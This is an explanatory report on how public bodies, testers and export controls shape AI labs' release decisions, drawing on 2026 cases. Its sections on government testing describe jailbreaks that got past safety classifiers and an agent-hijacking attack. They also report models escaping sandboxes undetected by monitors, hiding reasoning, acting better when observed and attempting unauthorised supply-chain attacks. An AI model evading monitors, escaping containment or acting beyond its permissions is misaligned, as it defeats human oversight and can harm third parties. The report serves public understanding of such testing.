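# Public bodies, nonprofits and standards organisations: what they can change about how AI is released and used

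## Release decisions, commercial incentives and the institutions outside the laboratories

AI laboratories are companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A laboratory's release decision is its choice of whether to make a trained model available, when, to whom and on what terms. It usually decides alone, and it can later revise any of these choices or withdraw the model. Governments, independent evaluators, standards bodies, public buyers, campaign groups and nonprofit organisations try to change release decisions, by means ranging from publishing test results to issuing legal orders. What they can achieve depends first on which choices there are to make and who makes them.

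### The stages of a release

A model starts in internal use by the laboratory's own staff and software agents. It may then go to limited release, in which a chosen group gets it before, or instead of, the general public. According to R&D World, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model this way to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing, and provided up to $100 million in usage credits.

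At the general access stage, the one most people know, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company keeps control of the weights, the learned parameters that make the model work, so it can watch for misuse, tighten its filters or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone can then run and alter the model and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025, lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of an existing model.

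These stages do not always come in order, and a model can be in two at once. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said at the start of September 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Terms also change after release. In the same week, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained of too many refusals. It expected safeguards to interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60% less often.

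Anthropic warned prospective investors in October 2026 that it might discover some capabilities only after deployment and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### Who decides

Many laboratories have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also name the people who decide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on development or deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit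 Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, are told afterwards. The policy requires their explicit approval only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead, that is, when Anthropic argues that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models pose anyway.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, but it promises a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the company gives itself thirty days for this analysis, starting when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

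At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group, which the company describes as a team of internal safety leaders, reviews test results and planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. Leadership then decides. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that a board committee oversees major releases. The policy also covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to meet Californian and European law. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

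Under these rules, outsiders mainly advise. OpenAI's safety group may ask independent experts for an opinion. Anthropic commits to a full external review only if the trust requests one, or if a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. It asks reviewers to comment within thirty days of receiving the report, which can be after the executives have decided. Anthropic is aiming for the review to come before the board and the trust consider the report.

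### Revenue, investors, computing and rivals

Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because the company filed for an initial public offering (IPO) of shares in October 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and the company had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts revenue in the previous quarter at $11.56 billion. The operating result is a better guide to the business than the net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, because $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* compares that quarterly operating loss with an operating profit of $974 million three months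 earlier, and notes that the spending commitments are nearly seven times the company's cash and short-term investments of about $132 billion.

These numbers matter for release decisions because customers pay largely by use, while many of the computing costs are fixed. Reserved computers cost the same whether or not there is a new model for customers to run on them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which summarises the risk section of the filing, slower growth than planned could leave Anthropic short of cash and raise the risk of default.

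Sharma (2026), a US delegate to the international committee on AI standards, urges boards to model a ninety-day delay before they approve any launch, in an opinion piece titled *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. As a rough estimate for Anthropic, if the $70 billion fell due evenly over the year, about $17 billion would come due in ninety days, close to a full quarter's revenue. But existing models would still bring in revenue, and Anthropic's cash would cover the bills several times over. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, stresses that the company still holds most of the money it has raised, and considers it profitable for the purposes that matter most. So one postponed launch would not ruin Anthropic. The harm would be more in missed sales targets, broken promises to customers and ground lost to competitors. Sharma doubts that a safety team can win the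 argument for a delay unless someone has explicit authority to pause a launch and a budget for doing so.

Investors also put pressure on laboratories. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Rivals determine the speed of that race, and Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

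Competition has already changed Anthropic's written rules. Its first policy, from 2023, included a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay in narrower cases, for instance when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

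OpenAI made a similar move earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing one of "critical" risk if a rival had already done so. But the policy itself allowed OpenAI to lower its required safeguards in response to a rival's release only if doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk, the company acknowledged the change publicly, and its protections stayed stricter than the rival's.

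Companies benefit from arguing that their rivals would go ahead anyway, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument but doesn't make it wrong. A single laboratory cannot bind its competitors, though an outside body sometimes can. Anthropic itself writes that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

Commercial incentives can also hold back a release. After the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. The September episode also suggests this. Both companies were preparing to go public, and in the same week one restricted its strongest capabilities while the other loosened its filters.

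### What researchers expect companies to do

Direct evidence on motives is scarce. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading laboratories, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether a company with AI that could significantly speed up AI research would deploy the system or keep it internal.

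Of the twenty people who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public deployment, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The most common reason for expecting public deployment was financial pressure, which came up in ten transcripts. Laboratories need revenue and new investment, and one startup founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive." Government intervention was the next most common reason, in seven transcripts. The main reasons for expecting companies to keep models internal were also commercial. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in twelve transcripts, and scarce computing power in ten. Some participants thought that computing power would be worth more to the company in its own research than in serving customers. One participant expected a laboratory to keep its largest model internal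 and sell cheaper ones trained on that model's outputs.

The counts deserve some caution. The sample was not random, and ten participants came through referrals and professional contacts. One author devised the categories alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the transcripts the same way, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify participants' overall positions. The abstract gives a higher figure for expected secrecy, 17 of 25, but it describes that expectation more loosely. The counts also show how many people raised a reason, not how much it influences a company's decisions. Most importantly, the participants were researchers predicting what would happen to one special kind of model, so the study is suggestive at best about ordinary releases.

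### Deployment logics

Institutions can have aims other than revenue. A deployment logic is the set of aims and rules by which an institution decides on release and use. In one hypothetical case, four institutions own the same model, which is good at finding faults in software.

A company following a commercial logic builds the model into PatchPilot, a subscription tool. It launches PatchPilot once it beats a competitor's product, sells it to any firm that can pay, and drops it if income falls below running costs. A ministry following a public-service logic offers School Scan free to every school, clinic and village council, and would consider it a success even if it always ran at a loss. A safety institute gives FixFirst to the volunteers who maintain widely used software, and admits others only after testers have tried and failed to make it write attacks. If the tests go badly, the institute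 delays wider release. An intelligence agency following a national-security logic gives Nightwatch to its own staff and the operators of the power grid without announcing it, and leaves some of the faults it finds unrepaired because it may want to use them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out its duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but the duty does not specify how much weight each should get.

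Appealing to the public interest does not settle the matter either. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out that governments and AI companies all claim to serve the public interest, which hides disagreement about what it requires. Majority preference is not an adequate substitute, because a majority may overlook a harm that falls mainly on a marginalised group. Company-run consultations, such as Anthropic's exercise in which 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for Claude, leave the company in control of the agenda. Cohen and Suzor conclude that people outside a company need standing ways to challenge its decisions. An outside institution can also change a release without improving it, since the ministry and the intelligence agency would each push for changes to PatchPilot that the other would dislike.

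### The outside institutions and how to judge their influence

Government testers examine models, usually before release, and tell the developer what they found. Regulators and ministries can order a company to change, restrict or withdraw a product. Independent evaluators test a laboratory's models or examine its safety practices, often with its cooperation. Standards bodies write technical or management requirements, usually by consensus of their participants. In the European Union, some of these texts, called harmonised standards, acquire legal effect. Public buyers put conditions into contracts. Campaigners and litigants use publicity and the courts, mostly once a product is in use. Nonprofit owners hold power inside a laboratory through shares or seats on its board. Public bodies that build models, such as universities and research agencies, make their own release decisions.

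Saying that any of these institutions influenced a decision means that the decision would have been different without it. The difference can come in four degrees.

| Degree of influence | What changes | PatchPilot, for example |
|---|---|---|
| No change shown | Nothing that evidence ties to the institution | A tester sends in a report and the company launches as planned |
| Disclosure only | What outsiders learn | The company publishes test results it would have kept back |
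| Terms of use or safeguards | Who may use the product, for what, and with which protections | The company blocks attack-writing for customers it has not verified |
| Timing, or a stop | When the product is available, or whether it is | The launch slips by six weeks, or the company withdraws the tool |

The scale measures how far a decision moved, which is a separate matter from how much good the move did.

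It is hard to tell how much a law has changed what AI companies do, partly because companies also influence laws. GovAI counts eleven companies that adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and it notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union then built on those frameworks. OpenAI now publishes a framework to satisfy some of those laws. If a law requires what a company was already doing, the company's compliance doesn't show that the law changed anything.

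Companies also choose whom to credit. A laboratory can look careful by naming a respected tester, but it has little reason to advertise that an official persuaded it to postpone a launch. OpenAI said it limited Astra because the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Officials or outside testers may have pressed for the same limits, but readers could not tell that from the announcement.

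Much of the evidence that could settle such questions is confidential. Anthropic's stated grounds for redacting a Risk Report include national security restrictions, contractual obligations to third parties, trade secrets and the danger that someone could exploit the information. Some influence leaves no record, because a company that expects an objection may change its plan before anyone objects. Linthicum's prediction about OpenAI describes this kind of influence and would be very hard to confirm.

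The most convincing evidence that an institution influenced a company is a dated sequence in which the company announces a plan, the institution intervenes, and the plan changes, especially if the company returns to the original plan once the intervention ends. An admission that embarrasses the company is also strong evidence. Comparison with a similar laboratory that faced no intervention can help, though there are few leading laboratories and they watch one another closely. A line of thanks in a launch announcement is weak evidence, and a case that rests on it alone belongs in the first row of the table, even though the tester may have changed a great deal.

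## Government testing before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best-known public institutes that test frontier models before release. AISI was founded in 2023 and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Companies do not have to act on either institute's findings, so the institutes' influence depends on what companies agree to show them and what those companies do with the results.

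### From the agreement to the report

Testing begins with a voluntary agreement between an institute and a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the number of American laboratories to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the 40 may include models already released. AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

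The laboratory then gives the testers early access, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about whether it could carry one out. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could build an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also showed them the live scores from its classifiers, the filters that flag harmful text. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

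Some tests measure what a model can do. In a test it published in December 2026, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and told each model to take administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company, but it does show how important the safeguards are.

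In other tests, known as red-teaming, testers attack those safeguards to see whether they hold. They look above all for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules.

The testers report their findings to the developer, sometimes in weekly or even daily meetings. The developer can then fix the problem, restrict access, postpone the launch or do nothing. It may also publish a summary in the model's system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI gave each institute its own section in the system card for GPT-5.5. Some of CAISI's work stays inside government, because its agreements allow testing in classified settings and other agencies can take part.

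### What the findings have changed

The best documented changes are repairs to safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI invited CAISI to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the team found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider takes over the agent's behaviour, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had received early access, but it attacked the released version, so OpenAI was repairing a product already in use.

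AISI's work on biological misuse came closer to a release decision. From May 2025 until the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, its testers attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The testing produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, fixed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

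Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got content past the filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, a flaw Anthropic then patched. They also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic says this jailbreak led it to fundamentally restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

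All three cases belong in the third row of the scale, a change in terms of use or safeguards. The evidence is weaker because both companies published their accounts on the same day, as part of the same publicity, and NIST later cited those posts as proof of CAISI's usefulness. But the accounts are far more specific than a simple acknowledgement, and a laboratory has little to gain from inventing a vulnerability that could have let strangers impersonate its customers. Neither company reports that a finding delayed a launch.

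It is harder to say how much safer the repairs made the products. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still break every system it tested. Laboratories also strengthen their safeguards for their own reasons, so AISI deserves credit for only part of that gain.

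GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a less reassuring case. AISI found a universal jailbreak in the model's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI probably did change its safeguards in response, which would make this case like the others, but the public has only the company's word that the change worked.

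Five months later, AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra changed only what outsiders learned. OpenAI's system card included an independent AISI review, which found the model more opaque than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist then published an essay warning that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. About a day later, the company announced that it was rolling the model out. OpenAI's own tests had already shown a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model, so the review mostly added outside confirmation and some awkward detail, such as that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

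Later that month AISI also reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks (which compromise software that other people rely on) without permission, and did so more often than previous OpenAI models. Before the launch OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The two statements can both be true because the tests differ, but readers know about the simulation result only because AISI, a government institute, chose to publish it.

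The testers' influence is hardest to find in release delays. OpenAI held Astra back in August 2026, but it acted on its internal evaluations and its own safety framework. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan. OpenAI's fuller account, *Path to Astra* (2026), also mentions a two-week pause in some training after an earlier security incident, but it doesn't mention a government tester. On the published evidence, the case belongs in the first row.

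On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Two days earlier, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had questioned Anthropic's chief executive in a call about the risks, and AISI had published a letter of warning the same day. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has published Anthropic's schedule from before the call, so it is unclear whether the plan changed because of it. OpenAI's postponement of GPT-5.6 that summer is more clearly linked to government, because it followed US concerns about cybersecurity, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). That pressure came from the government itself, which has powers that its testers lack.

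Test results can also help people who have no say in the release. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, advice that helps defenders whether or not the laboratory changes anything.

### Time, publication and remit

Outside testers have to fit their work to the developer's release schedule. They may get no access before a release, less than a week, or more than twenty working days. More time lets them design tests for the particular model, fix tests that fail and run them again, but it also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the launch. On GPT-5.5's tight schedule, testers found a weakness, the developer fixed it, and the model launched before the testers could check the fix.

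Short tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI has found that letting an AI agent use more computing changes the capability a test measures. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped the runs after one day would have missed many of its successes.

The institutes also have no general duty to publish, though AISI does so often. In late 2024 the two institutes released joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. By August, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports. The White House has also withheld the voluntary testing framework it finalised that month, according to CBS News'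 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If an institute does not publish its results, testing cannot reach even the second row of the scale, disclosure, unless the laboratory publishes them itself.

CAISI's agreements concentrate on national security, which in practice means cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of its newer tools, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the company Scale AI. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and they measure how much help a model gives a novice. A test like this can't show whether a chatbot gives bad debt advice, leaks private messages or treats job applicants unfairly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration's security framing overshadows risks to consumer protection,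 privacy and civil rights.

AISI also lists effects on society among its areas of testing, and it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter their users and admit to being AI. But the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic credit to it all concern security and misuse. A government institute can help AI companies most on these subjects, because it can draw on intelligence and weapons expertise that the companies don't have.

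### Who directs the testers

In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The executive branch could make these changes easily because it had created the centre itself, without an act of Congress that fixed its tasks or protected its leadership. NIST established the centre in February 2024 to carry out parts of a presidential order, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* explains.

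Its leaders have not lasted either. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and removed him within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that this followed the White House's realisation that he had worked for Anthropic. According to an account cited by Transformer, the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was still completing his hiring paperwork. A rule against former employees testing their old company would be reasonable, but the administration does not seem to have applied one before choosing him, and the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The director of NIST has since also run the centre.

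In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Former officials told AP the following month that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and more money, which it needs. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would have no way to tell.

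AISI is also part of a government department, and it can speak freely now partly because the prime minister agrees with it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham himself asked the institute to publish its warning letter. A government that disliked the warning could have kept the letter private.

### The argument for voluntary access

Supporters of the present arrangement reply that the institutes see unreleased models only because laboratories let them. The most useful access is also hard to compel. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI's testers, rebuilt them as results came in, and shared details of its safeguards that a real attacker would not have. AISI found some failures only because of this help. A company forced to cooperate might hand over a working model and little else, and if testers could block a launch, laboratories would have a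 reason to show them less. The laboratories also benefit from the relationship, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

The reply is a strong argument for close cooperation but a weaker one for having no fallback when cooperation fails. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reported that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning text. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Companies also choose which governments get access. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they had fallen behind when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to American organisations and AISI.

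Laboratories also decide when testing begins. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned about this in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments risk learning late what those models can do. AISI planned to respond with draft standards, which will also be voluntary.

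A law could guarantee a minimum, such as a fixed number of days with the final version of a model, and leave deeper collaboration to voluntary agreements. That would have closed the gap in the GPT-5.5 case without giving testers a veto. The law might also settle what government testing is for, now that laboratories have started to invite private evaluators such as METR. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, told AP that this trend leaves the government testers' mission unclear.

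### Models that are harder to test

Even generous access to models is becoming somewhat less useful to testers. On 2 December 2026 AISI reported, based on its own testing before release, that frontier models are becoming less monitorable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

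The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports an experiment that measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, so they have less to examine when a model needs to write less. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

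In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of its total. If it refused as often in that sandbox as elsewhere, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its protections off, and has no figures on how often models behave like this in ordinary use. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

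Another of its findings, more troubling for outside testers, is that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Government tests are always monitored, so a model that recognises one may behave better than it will for customers. A bad result is still strong evidence, because the model misbehaved even under observation, but a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI accepted a version of this point in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

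Testing itself has also become dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and it has since tightened the security of its test environment. An institute that asks for a powerful model without safeguards must be able to contain it. That takes money and specialised staff, and CAISI has much less money than AISI.

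The December results also included a newer model, code-named Derwent, which escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. AISI has not disclosed whose model it is, so customers can't use the number to choose between laboratories, though readers can still follow the trend across the industry.

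## Government orders that stop or restrict a release

Government testers cannot make a laboratory stop offering a model they find fault with, but other parts of government sometimes can. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI postponed the general release of another model at the government's request. By August the White House had written a confidential procedure for reviewing later models.

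### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The sequence began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. The announcement alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

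The White House then intervened informally over how Anthropic deployed the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House, which had no specific power to block a model and no fixed threshold for doing so. The White House had leverage because Anthropic did not want to make a poor relationship worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

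Officials were meanwhile working on a more general policy, which some of them publicly compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Tech Policy Press reported that a draft order from May would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and that the final order cut this to 30.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure for assessing AI models and getting access to them. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, leads a classified assessment of a model's cyberattack capabilities, and the agency's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to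 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence, clearance or permit.

The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners-only stage can last, so a developer and the government could agree never to offer a model to the public.

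### The export control of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a binding directive covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the newly launched public version of the same model, with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in September when it sued for the government's records.

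An export control usually requires a company to get a licence from the US Commerce Department before it sends a listed product, program or piece of technical knowledge abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first writing a general rule. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A chip designer in Texas may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer on its own staff can see certain drawings, because the engineer could carry the knowledge home. For the same reason, a directive about exports could apply to a French student in Boston as well as a bank in Paris.

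The reasoning fits a hosted model such as Fable less well, because users receive only its answers, not its weights. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

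According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the government did not order a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and people do not normally have to prove their nationality to sign up for a chatbot. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, where Anthropic may not know who they are. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by blocking everyone, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. A laboratory that could check nationality might have kept its American customers, and Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they now need such checks. Read literally, the directive also shut out the British government testers at AISI, who had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

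The government gave Anthropic no details of its concern in the letter. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, summarised reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak and that the White House feared China could gain access. At least one other company also warned officials, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

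Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Outsiders cannot settle who was right about the danger, because Anthropic is an interested party and the government has not published its evidence. The comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests there was no consistent standard. OpenAI released that model although AISI had broken its cybersecurity safeguards and could not properly check the fix, and the government issued no stop order. The difference may be justified, because weak safeguards matter more on a model that is more capable at hacking, but nobody had written down how much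 more they matter.

### The conditions for restoring access

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (around 100, according to Engadget), but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, Anthropic began to restore public access.

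According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for and report security risks, disclose any malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for its current and future models. It had also added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick said the previous two weeks had been spent working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

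This is the clearest case so far of a public body changing a release decision. A product already on sale disappeared within hours of the government intervening and came back when the government relented. The case belongs in the last row of the scale, a change in timing or a stop. It also belongs in the row above because of the new safeguards and the restricted return of Mythos.

It is less certain how much the promises added, because Anthropic was already testing its models with the government, monitoring for misuse and keeping customer data for thirty days to investigate jailbreaks. The more important change may be that the company now negotiates its future releases with a department that has shown it can switch a model off.

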